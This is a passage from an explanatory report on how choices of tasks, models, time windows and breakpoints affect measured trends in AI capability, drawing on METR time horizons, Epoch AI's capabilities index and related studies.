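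Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time on one of the five tasks. On the other four, success rates rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

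METR thinks Opus 4.6's high scores are probably legitimate and not a result of the model having seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. RE-Bench mostly involves optimising something, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of that kind. METR thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

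They matter more for Opus 4.6 than for other models because it is close to the limit of what the suite can measure, with few tasks left that are too hard for it. Weighting may add to the effect. Judging by METR's task names, each RE-Bench task is its own family and gets full weight, four times that of a task in a family of 16. Even so, the change is within the bootstrap's usual uncertainty of a factor of two.

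How much a 40% drop for one model changes the trend depends on how many models are included and how long a period they cover. Suppose 12 models are evenly spaced over three years and their horizons double every 131 days. If only the last horizon falls by 40%, the fitted doubling time rises to about 136 days. With five models spread over a single year, it would rise to about 166 days. The drop would also affect comparisons between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. With all tasks included, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. If the older model's horizon stayed at about 293 minutes without the public tasks, the ratio would be about 1.5.

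At 80% reliability, the horizons generally moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks. METR also tried leaving out all the SWAA tasks and, separately, removing the weighting by family size. Neither changed the horizons by more than 10%.

### A task contributor's reanalysis

Outsiders have also tested the trend in METR's original paper. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who wrote one of the tasks and doubted some of the human times used to calculate the horizons. For the contributor's own task, METR had only an estimate, based mainly on the time reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if that time was longer. The contributor says they were honest but dislikes the incentive. The contributor also says METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10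 hours for the hard version.

The contributor reproduced METR's main results and then removed every task with an estimated time. This made almost no difference. The trend for all models still reached month-long tasks before 2030, and the trend for models since GPT-4o reached them before 2028. This may be because most of the removed tasks were too hard for any model, so errors in their estimated times would hardly affect the curves.

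Next, the contributor kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had classed as fully private. The contributor first reported that this moved the projected date for month-long tasks to mid-2039 on the full trend and to mid-2032 on the trend since GPT-4o. METR researchers replied that the filter had also removed the SWAA tasks, which were private too. Without those very short tasks, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no successes, so they had no measurable horizon and dropped out of the trend. After restoring SWAA, the contributor corrected the dates to mid-2030 on the full trend, a delay of about half a year, and mid-2029 on the trend since GPT-4o, a delay of about two years.

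One of the METR researchers estimated how much precision the first version had lost. It used 32 of the 170 tasks, and since errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, this made the error about √(170/32), or 2.3, times as large. Losing the early models also cut the trend from six years to two, which made the slope about three times as uncertain. Together, these made the total error about seven times as large as in the paper. When the researcher extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend from the private HCAST tasks alone, the 80% interval for when models would be able to do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

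With SWAA included, the same researcher found a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with about seven in the paper, but with much larger error bars. Progress may therefore be slightly slower on private tasks, or the difference may be chance. The exercise also shows why a filter that sounds strict can make a result worse. SWAA tasks take less than a minute and reveal little about modern models, which is why METR could later leave them out with so little change. But the estimates for early models depend on them, and those estimates strongly affect the slope.

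Testing the ECI for flattering scores by dropping all 14 benchmarks for which Epoch AI relies on developers' own reports would create a similar problem. These are mostly the older tests used to place the weaker models on the scale. Without them, many of those models would lose their links to the rest of the data, and that alone could change the slope.

### Biases that the whole collection shares

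All of these methods resample or remove items from the collection researchers already have. If every part of that collection is biased in the same direction, every subset is too, and refitting won't reveal the bias.

In the earlier example, coding improves by 2 units a year and other skills by 1. An index with 30 coding benchmarks out of 40 rises by 1.75 units a year, but someone who cares equally about coding and other skills would want a figure of 1.5. Refitting the trend to random halves of the benchmarks would almost always give slopes between 1.6 and 1.9, and only about one in 4,600 would be as low as 1.5. The check would make the index look robust even though it would almost never produce the figure this person wants. Adding benchmarks in the same proportions would worsen the problem, because with 300 coding benchmarks and 100 others the range would shrink to about 1.7 to 1.8.

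Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If it does, their interval of 0.43 to 0.64 for the rate of progress applies only to collections with a similar lean.

The way researchers record scores can also create a shared bias. When a model has results for several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but scores contain some luck, so the best of five results will usually be higher than a single result. If newer models have more settings, their scores get a larger boost on many benchmarks at once, and dropping some of those benchmarks won't remove it.

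Human task times can have the same effect in METR's data. METR averaged the times of successful attempts only and mostly stopped people at eight hours, so the contributor argues that timed tasks, especially hard ones, may look shorter than they are. Estimated times might be too long, and most are for harder tasks. Together, the two errors would make progress look too fast as models move from timed tasks to estimated ones. Suppose estimated times are twice as long as they should be, and models make that move over two years. A true doubling time of 131 days would then appear as about 111 days. When horizons were under an hour, removing the estimated tasks revealed no such error. The test would be much harder to repeat on today's models, because METR has measured human times for so few of its longest tasks.

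To check for a shared bias, analysts need to suspect a specific cause and have data that differ in it. METR, for example, compared private and public tasks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI labs report with benchmarks they don't, and found no statistically significant difference. Such comparisons can only use differences already in the collection. METR's revision of its task suite went further by adding new tasks.

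The only remedy for subjects that the collection barely covers is new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Epoch would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, but it needs ones that can compare models released over a long period.

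## Counting only record-setting models or all models

Analysts have to decide which AI models to include when fitting a trend line. To draw a frontier envelope, they keep only the record-setters, meaning each model that scored higher than every model released before it, and fit a line to those. Alternatively, they can fit a line to every model in the data.

Suppose six models come out in one year:

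| Release | ECI | Record? |
|---|---|---|
| January | 130 | yes |
| March | 124 | no |
| May | 133 | yes |
| July | 128 | no |
| September | 132 | no |
| November | 137 | yes |

The line through the three record-setters rises by 8.4 points a year, and the line through all six models rises by 9.3. The slopes are similar, but a new model that sets no record changes only the second. If a developer releases a small, cheap model in December that scores 122, the slope for all models drops to 1.1 points a year.

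The envelope is more sensitive to lucky scores. Suppose there is no December model, but the May model scores 138 instead of 133 through luck in testing. The November model then no longer sets a record, and the line through the two remaining record-setters rises by 24 points a year. The slope for all models falls only from 9.3 to 8.4. Both kinds of swing would be smaller with dozens of models.

The envelope is better for predicting when AI will first be able to do something, because one capable model is enough. A line through all models shows how the average release is changing, which depends heavily on what developers choose to release. If they start to sell more small models, the average can fall even though models of every size are improving. Neither line shows the quality of the AI that people typically use, because a model with a hundred million users counts the same as one with a thousand.

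"All models" means all the models that someone tested. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch says it tends to test frontier models first and that its coverage of smaller models is "spottier". A little over half of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset met Epoch's criteria for a notable model, such as costing more than a million dollars to train or having over a million monthly users. A trend line through the whole dataset would describe models prominent enough to attract testers, so it would be a poor guide to the average release.

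### More releases push the record up

The best of many models tends to score higher than the best of a few, even if the average score is the same. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected gap between the best score and the average depends only on the number of models and how widely their scores spread, as measured by the standard deviation.

| Number of models | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | In ECI points, if the standard deviation is 5 |
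|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |

Going from 10 releases to 100 therefore raises the expected record by nearly 5 points, even if the average model is no better. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that is about four months of progress. If the number of releases per year grew tenfold over three years, the record would rise about 1.6 points a year faster.

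Counting only record-setting models changes the measured slope only when the number of releases or the spread of their scores changes. With ten releases every year and a constant spread, the record stays about the same distance above the average, so both trend lines have the same slope. More releases or a wider spread would raise the record relative to the average. If the standard deviation grew from 5 points to 8, the expected best of ten models would rise by 4.6 points.

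Releases aren't random draws from a bell curve, because developers design many models to be cheap or fast, and more models of that kind would not raise the record. The record depends on the number of serious attempts to build the best model, which has probably grown much more slowly than the total number of releases.

The source of the spread also matters. If it comes from real differences in ability, a higher record means that people have access to a better model, even if the typical developer has learned nothing new. But some of the rise in the record isn't real if the spread comes from measurement error. For example, Epoch gives OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With errors of that size, a tenfold increase in the number of equally good models would raise the apparent record by about 1.5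 points.

Uncertainty in the scores can also make it unclear which models set records. In Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a record-setter with 144.6 points, ahead of o1 with 142.7, but their uncertainty intervals overlap, so o1 may have been the better model.

### Taking each model's best setting

The same effect can occur within a single model, because the ECI uses the model's best score from any setting on each benchmark. Epoch AI does this to "capture the upper end of each model's capabilities", but part of the resulting increase in scores is due to luck.

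If a model has five equally good settings and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the five will score about 2.3 percentage points above the average setting. For a model that scores around 50%, this gap equals about 0.4 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a steep benchmark, and about 1.2 on WeirdML, a shallow one. Going from one setting to five would therefore add at most about a month of progress, and only once.

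More thinking can also make a model genuinely better, and this effect could be much larger. A measure of what a model can do at its best can fairly include this improvement, but most users won't pay for the highest setting on every task. The best setting may also differ between benchmarks. If a model does best at mathematics with high effort and at coding with medium effort, its ECI combines those two results and is higher than it would be with any single setting.

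An analyst who wants to compare models at similar settings needs a separate score for each setting. Epoch AI has published some of these, including scores for GPT-5 mini at medium effort and GPT-5 nano at high effort.

The choice of effort setting can also change the scale itself. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it wrote in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it had set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. Epoch's current explanation doesn't specify an effort setting. If GPT-5's best results were one point higher than its medium-effort results, and Epoch fixed those best results at 150 instead, every gap between models would shrink by about 5%, and a trend of 14 points a year would become about 13.3.

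### Epoch's four ways of choosing data points

In its April 2026 study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that its conclusions didn't depend on one choice of models.

| Method | Data points | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Small and cheap models drag down the trend |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | A growing number of variants, or one variant's lucky score, raises the record |
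| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Periods with many records get too much weight |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between each record and the next, read off daily | More frequent releases look like faster progress |

The daily methods weight models differently from a fit to records on release, as the records of early 2025 show. Epoch dates o1 to 17 December 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 to 16 April 2025. A fit to records on release counts each of these models once, but the daily maximum counts o1 for 104 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro for only 16, because o3 soon overtook it.

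The daily maximum stays flat between records while developers' unreleased models are presumably still improving, so it lags behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by 14 points a year. If developers release a new record-setter every six months, the daily maximum is on average 3.5 points below the frontier. If they release one every month, it is only 0.6 points below. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases would raise the measured level by almost 3 points and look like a burst of progress. Interpolating between records replaces the flat stretches with a slope, so the measured line would follow the true one in both cases.

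However, the interpolated line includes progress nobody could use yet. Halfway between the releases of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the line is at 143.7, while the best available model scored 142.7. Both daily methods also turn a small number of records into hundreds of data points without adding information. To account for this, Epoch tested the stability of its results by removing blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

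Epoch reports that its main conclusions, including a speed-up in three of the four measures it studied, held with all four methods. This is good evidence that the speed-up isn't simply a result of more frequent releases. But three of the methods use the same record-setting models, and the fourth uses the leading companies' main models, so all four measure progress at or near the frontier. They don't show whether ordinary models have also been improving faster.

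Interpolation also doesn't remove the effect of having more models, which makes the records higher. Counting only named releases comes closest to removing it, because this covers a limited set of numbered models from three companies. But it leaves out records set by other developers, such as xAI or DeepSeek, and relies on companies to number their models consistently.

### Algorithmic progress depends on the set of models

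AI models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them and partly because they find better ways to use it. Researchers call the second part algorithmic progress, and they usually measure it by how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues estimated it from this equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, and F is its training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The factor k sets how much capability rises with compute. The term b is the model's algorithmic quality, which is higher if the model reaches the same capability with less compute.

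To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training method, so that compute was the main difference between them. They had enough data for three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 capability units. They then calculated b for every other model with known or estimated compute and measured how fast b rose.

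Among models that set records for capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

Using models that set records for algorithmic quality (b) instead of capability raised the estimate to about ninefold. A small model can set a record for algorithmic quality with modest scores, far below the capability record, if its developer trained it with very little compute.

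A model is also more likely to count as a record-setter if its b is overestimated. An analyst who underestimates a model's compute by half, for example, will overestimate its b by 0.12 units, or almost five months of progress at the sixfold rate. Errors like this could explain some of the difference between the sixfold and ninefold rates.

Both of these estimates leave out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of another model, usually a larger one. A distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, so it can look more efficient than it is. Even so, including distilled models lowered the estimate slightly, to about fivefold. This version also added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to the calculation of k. Companies often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, so the two groups can't be cleanly separated. Ho and colleagues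 suggest that even o3 could be partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

The choice of models for estimating k makes a much bigger difference:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute, capability records | Yearly fall in compute, algorithmic-quality records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |
| LLaMA 2 only | 0.20 | 4× | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 only | 0.12 | 20× | 30× |
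| All models with compute data | 0.22 | 2.7× | 3.5× |

The estimates in the last row are probably too low. Newer models generally have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all models attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues also ran a regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together, and got a figure of about 20. They warn that the two effects are hard to separate with this method too.

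Another approach is to look for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues sorted models into ten overlapping capability ranges and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. In their example of how this can go wrong, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a monthly rate of progress would imply a reduction by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year. The comparison mostly shows that the two companies spent their compute differently.

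In a short summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give the rate of algorithmic progress as around six times a year. The full paper gives ranges of 1 to 50 for capability records and 3 to 40 for algorithmic-quality records. These ranges are so wide that the differences between five, six and nine aren't meaningful.

### The models that academic papers test

Academic papers on AI test yet another set of models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far these models trail the frontier in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a large research database and found 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from the papers, and two people labelled a sample to check its output.

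For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the highest-ECI model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. The gap was widening by 4.07 points a year, while the frontier rose by about 12.5. A trend through the models in academic papers would therefore rise by roughly 8 points a year, about two thirds as fast as the frontier.

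Part of the gap would exist even if researchers never used an outdated model. If they picked at random from ten current models whose scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the model they picked would score on average 7.7 points below the best one.

The size of the gap also depends on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had all the other data needed, the median was 3.52.

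This suggests that the headline figure may be too high, perhaps because papers take longer than six months to appear. But papers that give a date aren't typical. Among papers with accessible full text, 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers gave one. The median gap stayed positive under every assumption about dates, so the evidence that papers trail the frontier is stronger than the evidence for how far they trail it.

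Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis on two other scales. One was the rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that also combines benchmarks into a single score. Papers trailed the frontier by a widening gap on both scales.

Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "tier lag" for testing a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available. They counted a paper if its model had a sibling with a higher ECI that came out within 90 days of it and before the tests. Across 4,014 papers, the median gap between the two models was 12.63 ECI points. The median gap was also positive on the Arena scale, at about 112 rating points, but it was zero on the Artificial Analysis index. Gringras and Salahshoor don't determine why. Siblings could tie on the index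 because of rounding or because both were matched to the same entry.

The difference in ECI scores had to be positive, because only papers with a higher-scoring sibling qualified. Its size depends heavily on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the models compared were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the dataset dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day limit. Using that date cuts the median difference from 12.63 points to 8.54.

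## Time windows and breakpoints

When progress speeds up or slows down, the slope of a trend line depends on which years are included. Suppose an index stands at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in years 0 to 6, rising by 1 a year until year 3 and by 2 a year afterwards. A straight line fitted to all seven points has a slope of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for years 0 to 4 and 1.8 for years 2 to 6. Each slope is a correct average for its years, but none of them shows that the pace changed.

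### How a fit finds a breakpoint

To look for a change of pace, an analyst can fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint T:

before T: C = a + s₁t

after T: C = a + s₁T + s₂(t − T)

C is the index, t is the date and a is the starting level. The slopes before and after the break are s₁ and s₂, and the slope ratio is s₂/s₁. For any given T, least squares finds the values of a, s₁ and s₂ that make the squared errors as small as possible. A computer repeats this for many possible dates and keeps the date with the smallest total error. In the example, the search gives these results:

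| Break | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Year 2 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 2.27 | 0.43 |
| Year 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 1.82 | 0.43 |

Year 3 is clearly the best-fitting breakpoint because the example has no noise. In real data the errors never reach zero, and several neighbouring dates may fit almost equally well. The choice between them still matters because the slope ratio changes with the date.

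### Why searching produces false breaks

Two joined lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because a single line is the case where both slopes are equal. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

Standard tests for a breakpoint assume that the analyst chose the date in advance. If the analyst instead tries many dates and keeps the one with the strongest result, a false alarm is more likely. With ten unrelated dates and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, the risk of at least one is about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk in a search is lower than this, but still above 5%.

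False breaks are easiest to find near the end of a series. Suppose capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, and only one record-setting model has come out since the supposed break, three months after it. If that model scores 0.14 units above the old line, the slope appears to double. A gap of 0.14 units is about 3 ECI points, which is well within the uncertainty of many models' scores. A model released a full year after the break would have to score 0.55 units above the line to double the slope. Any slope ratio that depends on one or two new models has this weakness, including those Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

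A breakpoint search returns a best date even when progress has no sudden break, for example when it speeds up smoothly. In that case, the date is only the point where two straight lines best fit a curve.

Analysts can reduce the risk of finding a false breakpoint by choosing the date for a reason outside the benchmark data, such as the release of the first reasoning model, or by waiting to see whether later models stay on the steeper trend line. They can also run their breakpoint search on simulated data that contains no break and count how often it finds one.

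### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data before using it to look for a real break. They simulated capability growing at a known rate, based on the 0.55 units a year they had found in real data, and then growing faster from a set date. Benchmark difficulty also rose over time but didn't speed up. Their example settings used 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%.

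Treating the true capabilities as unknown, they then estimated them from the scores, picked out the frontier models, searched for the best breakpoint and calculated the slope ratio. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio passed a threshold.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected the speed of detection more than anything else:

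- Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.
- The size of the acceleration made little difference. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

The last result surprised Ho and colleagues. Using the method may require waiting for new frontier models, no matter how fast capability is rising.

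In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This makes its fast detection less impressive, because a method that readily detects accelerations where there are none will also detect real ones early.

How much an alarm should change someone's mind depends on how likely an acceleration was to begin with. Suppose the chance was 10% and the method detects every real acceleration. With a false positive rate of 38%, an alarm would raise the chance to 23%. The lowest rate, 14%, would raise it to 44%, and the highest, 54%, to only 17%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look, and call it "fairly *ad hoc*". A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real changes.

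The simulation's example settings give 60 models a year with at most seven or eight scores each, which is close to the real dataset's roughly 65 models a year with about seven scores each. In other ways, the simulated data are easier for the method than the real data. The scores come from the same equation that the method fits, so each model has a single ability, and each model takes a random set of benchmarks. This kind of simulation can't show how often a change in the mix of benchmarks would look like an acceleration.

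The simulated noise also follows a bell curve. Ho and colleagues ran four statistical tests of whether the errors in their real data do too, and the errors conflicted with a bell curve in three of them. The shape matters because an unusually large error can create a false record. The paper's main text and appendix also list different settings for the simulations, so the reported rates are best treated as approximate.

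### The break in April 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the search on real data from 2023 onwards, the best breakpoint was April 2024, although their chart's caption lists it as March. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it. The slope ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they hadn't detected an acceleration.

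The near miss means little in itself, because a real doubling will produce a ratio below 2 about half the time if estimates scatter evenly around the truth. A more serious problem is that Ho and colleagues give no confidence interval for the date or the ratio. The false positive rates don't make up for this, because they vary with the length of the observation period and the paper doesn't report a rate for a series with well over a year of data after the break, like the real one.

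Epoch AI later found much the same pattern in the published ECI, using data that run to December 2025. The best score grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, a 90% increase in the rate. The slopes from the 2025 paper convert to roughly 8 and 17 ECI points a year. The result therefore held after several months of new models and a change in the fitting method. Both analyses use Epoch's collection of benchmark scores and the same basic equation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

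#### Why the break comes before reasoning models

Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues point out that every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break.

Some of the early rise may be real progress in other models. In Epoch's table, the record rose from 127.3 points with a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 132.3 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in late May. Neither is a reasoning model. This evidence is weak, however, because the 90% interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro runs from 125 to 134.

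The fit can also put a break too early. Suppose progress was steady except for a single jump when o1-preview came out in September 2024, and the data points were spread evenly from January 2023 to August 2025. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a jump, so the best fit gets steeper before it happens. The best breakpoint would be at about the start of April 2024, more than five months before the jump. An April breakpoint is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

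A single jump can't explain the whole speed-up, because progress also stayed faster afterwards. Between o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record in Epoch's table rose from 142.3 to 154.0, or nearly 13 points a year, compared with about 8 before April 2024.

#### How the start date changes the acceleration

Ho and colleagues started their main analysis in 2023. Because this choice could also influence the result, they repeated the analysis with the earlier data included, which added about 100 scores. The slope ratio fell from 1.95 to about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024, and the estimated overall rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

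The 95% interval is 0.37 to 0.46 for the slower rate and 0.45 to 0.67 for the faster one. The intervals barely overlap because each is calculated for a fixed start date. Over three years, the difference between the two rates adds up to about 0.4 capability units, or 9 ECI points.

The longer series puts the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the second less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel more gradual. They also warn that the scores of the oldest models are especially unreliable.

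Epoch's table shows how much the rate before April 2024 depends on where the series begins. Each figure below is calculated from only two models, a starting model and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so it is much cruder than a fitted line. The record rose by 16.6 points a year from April 2024 to November 2025, calculated the same way.

| Starting model | ECI | Points a year until April 2024 | Rate after April 2024 divided by rate before |
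|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

Progress speeds up wherever the data series starts, but the size of the change varies widely. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models, and the record hardly improved for about a year after its release. A series that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts with a plateau, which makes almost any later progress look like a large acceleration. A series that begins in 2021 also includes the jump to GPT-4.

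A start date can also change which models count as record-setters. LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, scores 109 in Epoch's table, almost ten points below GPT-3.5, which Epoch dates to 2022. In a dataset that starts in January 2023, LLaMA-65B can set a record because GPT-3.5 is excluded. Weak early models such as LLaMA-65B probably explain much of the slope of 0.352 that Ho and colleagues found before the break. In their results, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by only 0.07 units, although Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year later.

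Epoch extended its data back to December 2021 and advises caution with scores from before 2023. In this edition of the index, the 90% interval is 115 to 133 for GPT-4 and 82 to 110 for Gopher. The evidence that frontier progress on these benchmarks was faster after mid-2024 is fairly strong, but the evidence that the rate almost exactly doubled is much weaker, because it depends on a few uncertain early scores.

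#### Would anyone have noticed at the time?

Ho and colleagues also fitted a single line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They chose a date just before reasoning models appeared, as the hardest case for a forecast. The line was slightly below the actual scores, and further below them when the fit included pre-2023 data.

The error was small even though the slope nearly doubled, partly because the line already included models released between April and September 2024, which made it steeper. Extending the slope of 0.352 from April 2024 would have left the line about 0.45 units, or roughly 11 ECI points, too low by August 2025.

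### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons also seem to have grown faster from 2024, but the date and size of the change differ. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would then double every five. Ho and colleagues cite a larger change from METR's original paper, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% acceleration.

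METR reports doubling times for three periods. The table shows the January 2026 figures for its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and the revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It includes 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
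| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Uses Time Horizon 1.0 values for models from before 2023.

The start date affects the measured trend more than the task suite does. Depending on the start date, the doubling time on the revised suite is 196 days (horizons grow 3.6-fold a year), 131 days (about sevenfold) or 89 days (about 17-fold).

Extending the trend widens these differences. METR's January figures give Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, would take almost five more doublings. That would happen in July 2028 at the rate since 2019, in September 2027 at the rate since 2023, and in February 2027 at the rate since 2024.

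The three periods overlap, so dividing one doubling time by another doesn't give a proper slope ratio. The figure since 2019 already includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. Measuring a change in 2024 requires comparing the years before it with the years after it, as Epoch did. This difference in method may be one reason Epoch's 40% is smaller than the differences in the table.

#### Why the full series didn't move

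Changing the task suite cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth but left the figure since 2019 almost unchanged. The longer-term figure held steady partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both versions of the long series start with the same three values. Those models are years older than most of the others and have very short horizons, so they strongly influence the slope.

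METR notes that the new long series fits a straight line slightly less well. This is as expected, given that the revision lowered the values for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. The slope of the line stayed the same but the points became more curved, so the long-run doubling time alone does not show the change.

The comparison since 2023 also involves a change in both tasks and models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had been far from the frontier. The number of record-setting models fell from 17 to 11. The old and new sets of models overlap heavily, but some of the difference between 165 and 131 days could come from the change in models rather than the change in tasks.

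METR changed its testing software at the same time. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the new software, and the three models it compared on the new tasks got similar results with both versions. But GPT-4o is near the start of the series since 2024, so lowering its value makes that trend steeper.

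#### A check on later models

METR first suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that suggestion relied on only six data points and was quite speculative. The post takes the revised figures of January 2026 as confirmation.

Part of the support is weaker than it looks because the revised suite shares most of its tasks with the old one and covers many of the same models. Models released after March 2025 are a better test because they couldn't have influenced the original suggestion. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026) put growth in the nine months since the paper at about sixfold. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would produce about 2.4-fold growth, and a four-month doubling time about 4.8-fold.

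The result clearly favours the faster trend and did not require a search for a breakpoint. But it is based on only a few models, and METR warns in the same note that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

#### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit had included a penalty on β, the steepness of a model's success curve, which made every curve too shallow.

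Fitting a curve that was too shallow made the horizons of strong models too long. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, and a shallower curve can match those successes only if its 50% point moves towards longer tasks. The effect was reversed for weak models, so their horizons tended to be too short. Both errors made the trend too steep.

The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR published the doubling times in the table above before making this correction. The size of the correction suggests that its effect on the trend is modest. If it lowered the newest model's horizon by 20%, left the oldest model's unchanged and had a steadily growing effect in between, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 94, and the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 days to about 137.

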